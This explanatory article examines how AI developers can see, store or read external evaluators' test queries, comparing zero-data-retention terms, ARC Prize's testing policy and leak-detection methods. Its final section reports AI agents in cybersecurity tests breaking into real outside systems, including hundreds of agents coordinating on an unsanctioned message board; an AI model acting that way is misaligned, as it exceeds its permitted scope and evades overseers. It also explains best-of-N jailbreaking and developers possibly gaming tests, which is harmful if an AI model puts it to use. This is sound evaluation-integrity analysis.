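# Keeping external evaluators' test queries confidential from AI developers

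## What a developer can see when outsiders test its model

In an external evaluation, someone other than an AI model's developer tests the model, usually to find out how capable it is or whether it could help a person do serious harm. The evaluator may be a government institute, a university group or a nonprofit that maintains a benchmark. It prepares test items, each containing a question or task and its answer or scoring rule. It then gives the questions and tasks to the model and scores the responses.

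Developers of the most capable commercial models seldom share the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Outsiders use such a model through an API, which lets their software send it text and receive text back. The developer usually runs the servers that handle these requests, so evaluators send their questions to the company whose product they are testing. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe this as common practice. They argue that researchers have focused mostly on protecting the developer's secrets during a test and have largely overlooked the evaluator's.

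### The path of one query

A test query consists of a test question and instructions, such as the format of the answer. For an unpublished biology test, for example, a script on the evaluator's machine copies a question without its answer key, adds the instructions and sends both to the model.

Outsiders on the network cannot read a test query while it travels from the evaluator to the developer. OpenAI says that it encrypts content in transit between the customer and itself, and between itself and its service providers. This protection ends when the query reaches the developer's side, which can be a subcontractor's machine. For requests to its US and European regional addresses, OpenAI relies on Cloudflare, a network company, to decrypt the traffic within the region.

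Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, which describes research rather than a finished product, identifies two servers where a prompt has to be in readable form. The API server splits the text into tokens, the short pieces a model computes with, and runs most of the logic for handling a request. The inference server runs the model. Staff with enough access to either server could read an evaluator's prompt.

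Safety classifiers, programs that score traffic for signs of misuse, also need readable input. OpenAI describes using system-level classifiers, classifiers on the model's activations (the internal values it computes while producing an answer), and offline detection afterwards for its recent models. A classifier can score a query without any employee seeing the text, but a flagged query may go to a human reviewer, and a question about growing a dangerous virus is likely to be flagged.

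According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), it is hard to keep a query encrypted while the model works on it. The computation multiplies the values of the input by the values of the weights, so the machine that does the multiplying needs direct access to both. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data without decrypting it, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it not yet mature enough for models of this size.

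While a test question is in memory, its secrecy depends on who controls the machine. A provider that runs its own servers can read everything in plain text, according to *OpenPcc* (2026), a design for private model serving. Any one of several routes is enough, including the host's operating system, the software that divides one machine into several virtual ones, telemetry and administrative interfaces. To avoid repeating work, servers also cache the attention states that the model computes from a prompt, and these can outlast the response. *OpenPcc* cites experiments that reconstructed prompts from such states alone. OpenAI says it may keep these states, in encrypted form, on the local GPU machines for up to 24 hours.

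Finally, a developer may have logs of the test queries. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes a July 2026 version of OpenAI's rules that gives access to stored API data to authorised employees who need it for engineering support, abuse investigations or legal compliance, and to specialised outside contractors. Anthropic has a tighter rule for its most capable models. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read retained conversations by default. A small set of approved reviewers can open them when, for example, an automated system has flagged the content, and a tamper-proof log records each access. If an evaluator uses the same models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the cloud company holds the retained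 copy instead of Anthropic.

### Training, storage and reading

Three questions are easily confused: whether the developer trains on a query, whether it stores the query, and whether anyone can read the query during processing. Zero data retention (ZDR) concerns only storage. It is the developer's contractual promise not to keep prompts and responses after processing a request. The answers below come from OpenAI's documentation and Anthropic's *API and data retention*, as both stood in November 2026.

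| | OpenAI's API | Anthropic's API |
|---|---|---|
| Does the developer train on the query? | Not unless the customer opts in | Not without the customer's express permission |
| Does the developer store it? | For up to 30 days, unless OpenAI has approved the customer for ZDR or a similar control | Under ZDR, not after the response goes out; for the Mythos and Fable models from version 5 on, 30 days, unless Anthropic authorises an exception |
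| Can the developer's systems read it during processing? | Yes, with or without ZDR | Yes, with or without ZDR |

A developer that promises not to train on a test can still keep a copy of it in its logs for a month. The promise is also open to interpretation. OpenAI promises not to use API data to "train or improve" its models, while Anthropic's wording covers "model training". An engineer who reads a question the model got wrong and writes fifty new problems like it has arguably not trained on the question.

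Promises about storage also have gaps. Even for a customer with ZDR, Anthropic may keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years, and in a biology or cybersecurity test, the questions most likely to be flagged are presumably the ones the evaluator least wants stored. An evaluator can also lose ZDR coverage by accident by using batch processing, which suits a long test because it bundles many requests into one job. Both companies require storage for batch processing, and neither makes it eligible for ZDR.

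Automated safety checks still run on queries under zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that the company's safety systems evaluate each interaction, and that staff receive a signal about the type of activity but not the text. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers. These accounts may well be accurate, but evaluators have to take them on trust. Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an outsider could verify whether a developer follows its own ZDR policy.

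### What the traffic gives away

The developer receives the question and the instructions in full. If the model works as an agent, running commands or opening files, the developer also receives the tool output, because each result goes back to the model in the next request. How much more the developer sees depends on the test. Under *ARC Prize Verified*, the testing policy of the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs puzzle benchmarks, a model taking the ARC-AGI-2 test gets a grid puzzle and returns an answer. In ARC-AGI-3, the model plays a game through a series of actions, so the developer receives the test environment piece by piece.

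Besides the text of each request, the developer can see which account sent it and when. OpenAI classes account details, usage statistics and billing records as "system data", separate from customer content, so removing the content from the logs does not make the customer anonymous. The timing and order of requests can also reveal a test. A burst of 120 unfamiliar grid puzzles from one account a week before a launch is easy to recognise, and if the same question arrives forty times in a row, the evaluator probably wants a reliable average.

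Evaluators normally don't send the developer the answer key, but there are exceptions that are easy to overlook. An evaluator who uses a second model from the same developer to grade the responses has to send that model the scoring rule, and often the correct answer. An evaluator who uploads the whole test to a developer's hosted evaluation service also shares this information. OpenAI's service keeps the data until the customer deletes it and is not eligible for zero data retention (ZDR).

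Test questions are very useful to a developer even without the answers. Its specialists can work out the answers, and it may have a stronger unreleased model that can do so in minutes. Solutions to puzzles and programming tasks are often easy to check once found. The developer may not even need the exact answers, since the topics, format and difficulty are enough to produce similar training problems. It can also see its model's responses, and so roughly where the model is weak.

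Exposure can harm a test in four ways:

- The developer trains a later model on the items, deliberately or through careless data handling, and the score then partly measures memory.
- Staff who have seen the items tune the model towards them, which raises the score without a matching gain in the ability that the test is meant to measure.
- A developer that recognises the evaluator's account treats it specially, for instance by serving a different version of the model from the one the public gets.
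- A question about pathogens or cyberattacks can itself contain hazardous information, which each additional copy makes easier to steal.

Bucknall and colleagues compare special treatment to the Volkswagen emissions case. Volkswagen installed software in certain cars that detected emissions tests from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. In ordinary driving, the emission controls underperformed. Bucknall and colleagues point out that an AI developer would not need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and keeps control of the model throughout. They do not accuse any developer of having done this, but they argue that an evaluator would have no good way to rule it out.

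### Public, semi-private and private tests

Benchmark makers have responded by sorting their items according to who has seen them. A public set is open to everyone, including the people who assemble training data. A fully private set has been shown to nobody outside a small circle the evaluator trusts. The ARC Prize Foundation also has what it calls a semi-private set, whose items are unpublished but have been sent to developers' servers. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 semi-private tasks and 120 fully private ones. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the fully private tasks are "theoretically free from leakage", while the semi-private ones carry some risk because commercial APIs have received them.

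The private set, which is the least exposed, therefore can't be used to test the models people most want to measure, so the foundation keeps it for its own competition and scores commercial models on the semi-private set. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's o3, which ARC's makers tested only on semi-private tasks. The foundation requires zero-data-retention (ZDR) agreements from the providers and releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year to replace exposed tasks with fresh ones.

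It also watches the gap between public and semi-private scores. If models usually do better on the public tasks and the gap narrows, the semi-private tasks may have leaked. This seems a fairly rough check. In ARC-AGI-3 the public tasks are harder, so the foundation expects higher semi-private scores even without a leak, and a leak would widen the gap.

### The mutual privacy problem

Model owners and evaluators both have information they want to keep confidential. Bucknall and colleagues use sets to describe this conflict. Here, M is the model's owner and E is the evaluator.

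- I_M and I_E are what each of them knows.
- P_M is the part of I_M that the owner wants to keep from the evaluator, so that P_M ∩ I_E = ∅. P_E is the evaluator's counterpart.
- R_E is the part of I_M that the evaluator requires from the owner. R_M is the part of I_E that the owner requires from the evaluator.

There is a privacy problem if P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅, that is, if the evaluator requires something that the owner wants to keep private, or if P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅, which is the same conflict with the roles exchanged. If both intersections are non-empty, the problem is mutual. (The paper's own explanation of P_M ∩ R_E has the roles the wrong way round: it describes an owner who wishes to know something that the evaluator would keep private, which is P_E ∩ R_M. The symbols are consistent, and since the authors add "or vice-versa", the definition of the mutual problem survives the slip.)

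Ordinary disclosure cannot solve such a problem. If the owner hands over everything the evaluator requires (R_E), all of it becomes part of what the evaluator knows (I_E). Any of it that the owner wanted to keep private (P_M) is then in P_M ∩ I_E, which the owner wanted to keep empty. With ordinary disclosure, either the owner gives up a secret or the evaluator gives up a requirement.

For example, a government institute might have a biology test with 200 unpublished questions on handling dangerous pathogens. P_E contains the questions and their answer key. The developer wants to be sure that the testers stay within the agreed limits, and the simplest way is to read what they send, so R_M contains the questions. The developer doesn't need the key, so P_E ∩ R_M is the set of 200 questions. P_M contains the model's weights and activations. The institute would like the activations because they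 might show knowledge that the model's written answers do not, so P_M ∩ R_E contains the activations. Both intersections are non-empty, so the problem is mutual.

If the institute settles for written answers and asks for none of the developer's secrets, P_M ∩ R_E is empty and only the evaluator's side of the problem remains. Many tests through an API are roughly like this. If the developer would also accept some reliable assurance about the questions instead of seeing them, P_E ∩ R_M is empty too. Bucknall and colleagues concede that owners may have no explicit need to see the test data, only an indirect reason to look. Much of the disagreement about confidential testing is about whether such an assurance can be good enough.

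*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a rehearsal by the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. The arrangement kept a biology dataset private to the institute and a model's weights private to Anthropic, though Anthropic could read the code that fed the questions to the model. Both the dataset and the model were public stand-ins.

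### Input privacy

The rehearsal aimed at what Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) call input privacy, "the ability to process information that is hidden from you", and to let others process your information without revealing it to them. It is one component of the general framework they propose in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* for controlling who can know what, when, and what they can do with it. Their example is a sealed envelope, which the postal service can deliver without reading the letter.

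Their formal definition of input privacy is stricter than the envelope analogy suggests. The parties that do the computing must not be able to learn the inputs, the intermediate values or the outputs, apart from any output meant for them. For a model test, this means hiding the question, the cached attention states and the responses. The responses need hiding because a long one usually gives the question away. Output privacy is a separate property, which concerns what the recipient of a result can infer about the inputs behind it. An evaluator who tried to work out the weights from the model's answers would be attacking the developer's output privacy.

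Under zero data retention (ZDR), the developer's machines still process the query in readable form, so ZDR does not provide input privacy. It does remedy what Trask and colleagues call the copy problem, in which someone who receives information typically faces no technical limit on how they use it, though they may face legal or social penalties.

People who agree on this still differ over whether a developer should see or keep an evaluator's queries. The ARC Prize Foundation relies on contracts. The argument for contracts is that they work with today's commercial services and remove the stored copy from which most later misuse would start. Anthropic says it has to keep its most capable models' traffic for a while because some attacks only become visible across many requests. Another argument for letting developers see tests is that they can then help evaluators run them better. Others would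 have a cloud company or a neutral intermediary host the model, so that queries never reach the developer's servers. OpenMined and its partners favour putting both the tests and the weights in secure enclaves, processor environments whose memory the hardware encrypts so that the machine's operator cannot read it. The most demanding proposal is for the model to compute on queries that stay encrypted throughout, so that evaluators do not have to trust the hardware either.

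## The case for zero-retention agreements

With a zero-data-retention (ZDR) agreement, an evaluator can test a new model as soon as the developer grants access. The evaluator uses the same API as other customers, so nobody has to move the weights, rent special hardware or rewrite the software that runs the model.

The ARC Prize Foundation requires zero data retention (ZDR) from every provider and has tested nearly the whole industry on those terms. Its *Results* page lists 38 entries from 14 companies, dated between 9 June and 20 November 2026, including the strongest public models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

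The tests can be large. The foundation ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the interactive ARC-AGI-3 benchmark at six levels of reasoning effort, each with two kinds of supporting software. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the twelve runs cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each. The software that gave the higher scores used compaction, which condenses a long conversation so the model can continue it. OpenAI says that compaction on its servers retains no data when storage is off, so evaluators can use it under ZDR.

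Evaluators also benefit from the bargaining power of other customers. OpenAI sells its most capable models to organisations that handle health data, financial records and proprietary research. If it secretly logged all traffic covered by zero-retention agreements, it would be deceiving those customers too, and being found out would hurt it far more than a better benchmark score would help. This argument is weaker against a targeted breach, because a developer knows which account belongs to an evaluator and could log that account alone.

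### What OpenAI's promise covers

OpenAI promises zero-data-retention customers that it "does not retain their prompts or model responses after a request is processed" and that its staff cannot review the content.

ZDR keeps customer content out of the abuse monitoring logs and overrides any request to store a response. OpenAI also offers a weaker control, Modified Abuse Monitoring, which only keeps content out of the logs. An evaluator with the weaker control has to switch storage off itself, because one of OpenAI's main interfaces otherwise keeps responses for at least 30 days. ZDR can also vary between projects in the same organisation, so an administrator who creates a new project for a test should check its setting.

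The promise has several exceptions and gaps:

- OpenAI scans images and files for child sexual abuse material. It keeps any image that its classifier flags, even under ZDR, and a person reviews it. The law requires the company to report apparent cases.
- OpenAI can make a model ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer, after written notice. It may then keep that customer's content in encrypted logs, which its staff do not read unless the law requires it.
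- If OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity", it can instead keep the content that its classifiers flag and have people read it. This also requires written notice.
- Some features store data regardless of ZDR. Besides batch processing and hosted evaluations, they include uploaded files and hosted agents.
- Tools that run code on OpenAI's servers may hold temporary files until their container expires. If the model calls a third party's server, that company's retention policy applies.

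The clause on severe risks is unlikely to affect most businesses, but an evaluator who spends a week asking a model about pathogens or network intrusion is much more likely to trigger it, because those queries look like the activity the clause describes. The evaluator would at least get a warning and could stop the test before the new terms took effect.

OpenAI's definition of customer content excludes schemas, which are templates that customers can send to force the model's answer into a fixed format. OpenAI counts them as "system data" instead. If an evaluator puts the answer options of a multiple-choice question into a schema, ZDR does not protect that part of the test.

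OpenAI's automated checks still run under zero data retention (ZDR), and the company is adding Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across related requests. Under OpenAI's wording, ZDR keeps customer content out of the abuse monitoring logs, but not necessarily the classifier outputs. After a biology test, the company might therefore know that one account had triggered 140 alerts in an afternoon, even if it had none of the questions. ZDR also doesn't prevent a developer from recognising a test in progress and serving a different model.

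### The 2025 court order

OpenAI's 30-day limit on ordinary logs has an exception for legal duties. This became important on 13 May 2025, when a federal court in New York, hearing copyright infringement claims by The New York Times and other news organisations, ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data". OpenAI's formal objection, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al Entry 598* (2025), quotes this wording and calls the order sweeping and unprecedented. According to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*, the court refused within days to reconsider or narrow it.

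The order covered API customers on ordinary terms. OpenAI said in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that the order did not affect customers using zero data retention (ZDR), because the company had never stored their prompts or the model's answers and so had nothing to preserve.

OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. But MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) explains that, under the agreement between the parties, OpenAI continued to hold earlier data unless it came from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. If an American evaluator ran a private test through the ordinary API in June 2025, its questions may still be in OpenAI's legal archive. OpenAI says that only a small, audited legal and security team can access the archive, and only to meet legal obligations.

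The episode is a good argument for not storing queries, because a court can order a company to keep logs it had planned to delete, but only if those logs exist. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI kept its ZDR promise, since the claim that it had no such data comes from OpenAI itself.

### ARC Prize's testing policy

ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* acknowledges "the possibility of limited leakage over time" from the semi-private set and describes several precautions besides ZDR. The foundation signs confidentiality agreements with providers where applicable. It turns off web search during tests, because a model that searched for help with a puzzle could leak it to the web. It also limits how many models it tests, partly to reduce exposure.

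*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that the foundation also declined to run its verified evaluations on Fable 5 when Anthropic required 30-day retention for the model in June 2026. The model now appears on the results page with scores, however. The foundation is more flexible about other rules. Its policy caps spending at $10,000 per run, but all twelve GPT-6 Astra runs cost more.

ARC Prize's other main defence is to replace its tests. The first ARC benchmark came out in 2019, and ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in September, less than six months after the test's launch. Capability tests now have short useful lives, which helps the case for contracts because an agreement only has to hold while the test is useful. This argument doesn't apply to questions that are dangerous in themselves, such as one that helps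 someone make a pathogen more transmissible, because they are just as hazardous after every model can answer them.

### What the score comparison can detect

For commercial models, the foundation tracks how the gap between scores on its public and semi-private tasks changes over time. When outsiders ask it to verify an open-source submission, it accepts the new score only if the public and semi-private results differ by no more than 10 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. The limits vary because ARC-AGI-2's two sets are close in difficulty, while ARC-AGI-1's public tasks are easier than its semi-private ones and ARC-AGI-3's are harder.

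This rule can catch a submission that its makers have tuned to the public tasks, because it scores much higher on those than on the semi-private ones. But if the semi-private tasks leaked, a system could train on both sets. On ARC-AGI-2, such a system would do well on both and pass the check.

The comparison also becomes less sensitive to leaks as models improve. Suppose a model can solve a share *a* of the semi-private tasks without a leak. If a random share *x* of the tasks leaks and the model solves all of those, its score rises from *a* to *a* + *x*(1 − *a*), because the leak only helps with tasks it would have failed. The table shows the share of tasks that would have to leak to raise an ARC-AGI-2 score by 3 points.

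| Score without a leak | Share of tasks that must leak | Number out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | about 7 |
| 90% | 30% | 36 |
| 95% | 60% | 72 |

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026. A model that reached this score without having seen the tasks could gain at most 4.2 points, even if every task leaked.

Chance alone can produce gaps of a similar size. On a set of 120 tasks, 3 points is fewer than four tasks. If a model solves 90% of the tasks in a pool, the difference between its scores on two sets of 120 drawn independently from that pool has a standard deviation of about 3.9 points. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports, for example, that this Anthropic model solved 115 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 tasks (95.8%) at its highest reasoning setting but scored 90.4% on the semi-private set. An open-source submission with that gap would fail the 3-point rule.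 At a lower setting, the model's two scores were within 3 points of each other.

Trends over time are also hard to interpret when models change this fast. OpenAI's best ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 7.78% in July 2026 to almost 100% in September. When the public and semi-private scores are both close to 100%, the gap between them must be small, whether or not there was a leak.

The foundation found its clearest sign of contamination in a model's reasoning. ARC puzzles reach a model as grids of numbers, and the foundation's prompts mention neither ARC nor colours. Yet *ARC Prize 2025* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC assigns to those numbers. The model had evidently learned a good deal about ARC. But the colour scheme is public, so the model's use of it does not indicate that any semi-private task leaked. The foundation says it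 cannot determine whether the resulting overfitting was accidental or intentional.

### Terms at Epoch AI and METR

Some evaluators have less strict terms than the foundation's. OpenAI commissioned the research group Epoch AI to write 300 difficult mathematics problems for its FrontierMath benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns the problems and has access to the questions and solutions for all but a holdout set of 50, for which it receives only the questions. A ZDR agreement would do little to protect the other problems, since OpenAI already has them with their answers.

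Epoch AI relied on a promise about use instead. A statement from Epoch AI's side in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a LessWrong forum discussion, describes "a verbal agreement" that OpenAI will not use the materials in training. One commenter urged Epoch AI to get this in writing and offered an even bet that OpenAI would refuse. The 50-problem holdout set is a sounder protection, because Epoch AI can compare scores on problems whose solutions OpenAI has with scores on problems whose solutions it lacks. OpenAI could still solve the holdout problems itself. They are hard enough that this would once have been expensive, but stronger models have made it much cheaper.

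Epoch AI also has to prevent leaks from its own publications. It publishes full transcripts for most of the benchmarks it runs itself, behind a test that blocks automated visitors. For FrontierMath, it publishes only the transcripts for ten public questions.

METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI systems, has unusually deep access to developers' models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR (2026) says that its staff can log in to most services only from preapproved devices, and that researchers can view transcripts only from models they are authorised to see. These rules protect the developers' secrets from the evaluator. They also suggest that developers have more bargaining power. An evaluator has more to lose by breaking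 a confidence, because it could lose the access its work depends on, while a developer would lose one source of test results.

### Can anyone check?

Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an outsider could verify a ZDR policy, which is the main objection to relying on one. Copying a text leaves no mark on the original, so the evaluator has nothing to inspect. Even a thorough search of the developer's storage could miss a backup or a crash report.

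Still, an auditor with access to the developer's systems could examine ZDR more easily than a promise to delete data later, because the auditor could follow a request through the software and look for any step that writes its content to disk. The auditor could also send the model a unique string and search the logs for it. These checks would give reasonable assurance about the systems the company had shown, on the day of the audit, but would not rule out a logging rule that someone switched on for one account the following month.

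When OpenAI and Anthropic outlined plans in August 2026 to monitor business customers' traffic without having their own staff read it, *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* noted that neither company had published an independent audit of its design. The ARC Prize Foundation introduced its academic panel as a group that would audit its testing process, but the current policy describes the panel's work as a high-level review that does not cover every individual result. The panel's remit is also limited to the foundation's procedures and does not include developers' servers.

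Penalties can make up for some of this. If the foundation has reason to believe a submission broke its policy, it can investigate, remove the results, publicly announce the removal and bar the company from future tests, permanently if necessary. The published policy does not mention fines. All the AI companies that fund the foundation have agreed to the policy. The foundation says donations don't influence testing, though excluding a donor would presumably still be uncomfortable.

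For a large developer, the loss of commercial trust would matter more. Suppose cheating on a test would bring $5 million worth of good publicity, and exposure would cost $1 billion in lost contracts. Cheating would then lose money on average if the chance of exposure were above 0.5%. The chance may well be higher, because many engineers handle training data and any of them could become a whistleblower or a witness in a lawsuit. But this calculation applies to a decision by the company. The risk of losing contracts does little to deter a careless employee who copies a log into the wrong folder, or a team under pressure that does not expect anyone to ask about the data it used.

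### Planting invented facts

Evaluators can look for some breaches themselves by planting information that a model could learn only from their prompts. Suppose an evaluator invents fifty facts, such as the departure time of a ferry between two fictional islands. It writes four versions of each fact and chooses one at random to include in a prompt. A year later, it asks the developer's new model fifty multiple-choice questions, with the four versions as the options.

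A model that did not train on the prompts can only guess. It has a one in four chance on each question and will get 12.5 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 3.1. The probability of getting 20 or more right is the sum of the binomial probabilities from 20 to 50:

P(X ≥ 20) = Σ C(50, k) × 0.25^k × 0.75^(50−k) ≈ 0.014

A model that had never seen the facts would have about a 1 in 72 chance of scoring 20 or more by guessing, so a score of 20 would be good reason for suspicion. It would be weaker evidence if the evaluator had tested many models. Among 38 such models, the chance that at least one would score 20 or more is about 41%, if their guesses are independent. A threshold of 25 correct answers is safer, since a single model has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of reaching it by guessing.

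A high score would not prove that the developer had broken its agreement, because the facts might have leaked from the evaluator's own computers or from another company that received the same prompts. Planting a different set of facts with each company would help tell these cases apart. The evaluator also needs new facts for each round, because the quiz sends the old ones to the developer again.

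An evaluator can conclude much less from a low score, because a model may not memorize a fact that appears only once among trillions of words of training data. The next table gives the chance of reaching 20 correct answers if the model has memorized some of the facts and guesses the rest.

| Facts remembered | Chance of 20 or more correct |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 10 | 56% |
| 15 | 96% |

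If the evaluator starts with a 10% suspicion that the developer trained on its prompts, and expects that a model trained on them would remember five of the planted facts, a score below 20 should lower the suspicion only to about 8.9%. The quiz also cannot detect misuse that does not involve training on the prompts themselves. For example, a model that had practised on imitations of the test questions would get only about 12.5 of the planted facts right.

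## The case for letting the developer see evaluation traffic

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention (ZDR) for its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. To use them, customers with ZDR agreements, including evaluators, had to let the company keep their prompts and the models' answers for 30 days, which Anthropic said was for safety. Others favour letting developers see tests because developers know their own models best and could help outsiders test them properly, or because a test that only the evaluator can read may be a bad one.

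### Attacks spread over many requests

Anthropic says that some attacks only become visible across multiple requests, and gives best-of-N jailbreaking as an example. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. In a best-of-N attack, someone sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. If each version independently had a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 300 would work is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. Real versions are not independent, because a model that refuses one wording will probably refuse similar ones, so an attacker may need many more.

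A classifier that scores each request separately may block 299 of these prompts and miss the one that works. If the company has kept the requests, it can compare them and see that one account sent reworded versions of the same question all afternoon. Anthropic makes the same point about state-sponsored espionage and data extortion campaigns, in which a single step can presumably look like ordinary programming work. Its article gives no figures for how many attacks it has caught this way.

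Evaluators' traffic can look very much like an attack. An evaluator testing a model's safeguards has to try to break them, and may run a best-of-N attack to do so. The developer's servers then receive the same text a real attacker would send. Exempting evaluators' accounts from monitoring would also give attackers a good reason to steal them.

The safety argument is even stronger when the evaluator has a version of the model without safeguards. Bucknall and colleagues explain that evaluators who want to measure a model's full capabilities need a "helpful-only" version, which its developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. For example, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions at launch. Evaluators testing that version learn a lot about its safeguards but very little about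 the model's underlying knowledge. But anyone who gets hold of a helpful-only version can use that knowledge, and monitoring is then one of the few protections left.

Developers may also want to confirm, while a test is running, that evaluators are staying within their safe harbour, which Bucknall and colleagues describe as legal protection for tests that would otherwise break the terms of use. A report after the test could show whether the evaluators had kept to the agreement, but it would come too late to stop a breach.

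This reasoning applies to some evaluators much more than others. A missing laptop could do real damage if it belonged to a government institute with a helpful-only model and a list of questions about pathogens, while a nonprofit that sends grid puzzles to the public version of a model poses hardly any risk. Because only a few organisations get helpful-only versions, a developer could protect those versions in other ways, such as limiting access to named people on approved devices and capping the number of requests.

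### Anthropic's retention rule

Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits the retention rule to models whose capabilities are a substantial step up from earlier generations and create elevated risk if misused. The first two, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, share an underlying model. Fable 5 has additional safeguards and was open to everyone, while only approved partners could use Mythos 5. Retention applied on every platform, so an evaluator could not avoid it by going through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* noted that the rule overrode prior zero-retention agreements. Evaluators could still use those agreements for older models.

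Anthropic restricts and logs human access to the retained text and, according to Forrester, does not train on it. The company deletes the text after 30 days unless its automated systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. Some organisations can also use their own encryption keys and get a record of every access.

These limits protect a puzzle benchmark better than a biology test, because a grid of numbers is unlikely to set off a filter for dangerous content.

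Even so, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a puzzle benchmark, refused to hand over its questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that the foundation would post verified results for Fable 5 if it could test the model without sharing them. An exception for Anthropic would have made it hard to turn down the next developer that asked. Some other evaluators also withheld proprietary prompts, but Artificial Analysis and Vals AI published scores, and some of Vals AI's tests are proprietary.

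Anthropic then temporarily withdrew its latest models, which would have delayed testing anyway. On 24 July it released Claude Opus 5, which is not a covered model. ARC Prize published scores for Opus 5 on all three versions of its benchmark. It tested two versions at the same two reasoning levels, but tested ARC-AGI-3 at only one of them because the testing window was short.

By then the foundation also had some idea of how the Fable models did on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that, according to ARC Prize, "Fable-class" models reached around 20%, but did not specify the tasks. The foundation may have used the 25 public demonstration games, which it could run without exposing anything. That would fit its official results, which have no ARC-AGI-3 score for Fable 5.

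Anthropic changed its data retention rule at the start of September. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that businesses had objected that the rule made it difficult to use the company's best models with sensitive information. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system that keeps monitoring data in cloud storage controlled by the customer. Until that system is ready, eligible customers get zero data retention (ZDR) on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

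The foundation now lists scores for every Fable model. The table combines its results with the terms Anthropic offered.

| Model | Date listed | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 | Anthropic's retention terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 9 June | 98.5% | 89.2% | None | 30 days; from September, ZDR for eligible customers |
| Opus 5 | 24 July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% | ZDR available |
| Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 97.5% | 90.0% | None | 30 days, or ZDR for eligible customers |
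| Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% | 30 days; some organisations are eligible to use Fable with ZDR |

The ARC Prize Foundation does not give the terms of these tests. The dates don't help much, because they appear to be the models' release dates. Fable 5's date is the day the retention rule took effect, and the foundation refused to test the model that month. But the foundation's policy still required ZDR from all providers in November and mentioned no exception for Fable. Most likely, Anthropic gave the foundation ZDR, perhaps under the September offer, and the foundation then ran the tests it had put off.

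If so, evaluators owe this mostly to other customers. Anthropic says it developed the new system with more than 100 of them, in industries such as finance, healthcare and law. A later version of Anthropic's *Covered Models* says the system is for organisations whose privacy or regulatory obligations make it difficult to let Anthropic hold their data. A hospital clearly has such obligations, but a small benchmark nonprofit may have only its own testing policy. An evaluator that does not qualify still has to let Anthropic hold its data for 30 days.

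The September offer also weakens the safety argument a little. Anthropic was willing to go a few months without retaining some customers' traffic, so it presumably thought that knowing who those customers were partly made up for the loss. Developers generally know who their evaluators are too, especially the ones who receive helpful-only models.

### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed four cases between July and September in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*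 (2026) that the models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed similar incidents with their models.

A test can therefore harm people who have nothing to do with it, so somebody needs to watch while it runs. The Hugging Face attack also supports Anthropic's point about patterns, because a reviewer who read one agent's transcript could easily have missed that hundreds of other agents were working on the same thing.

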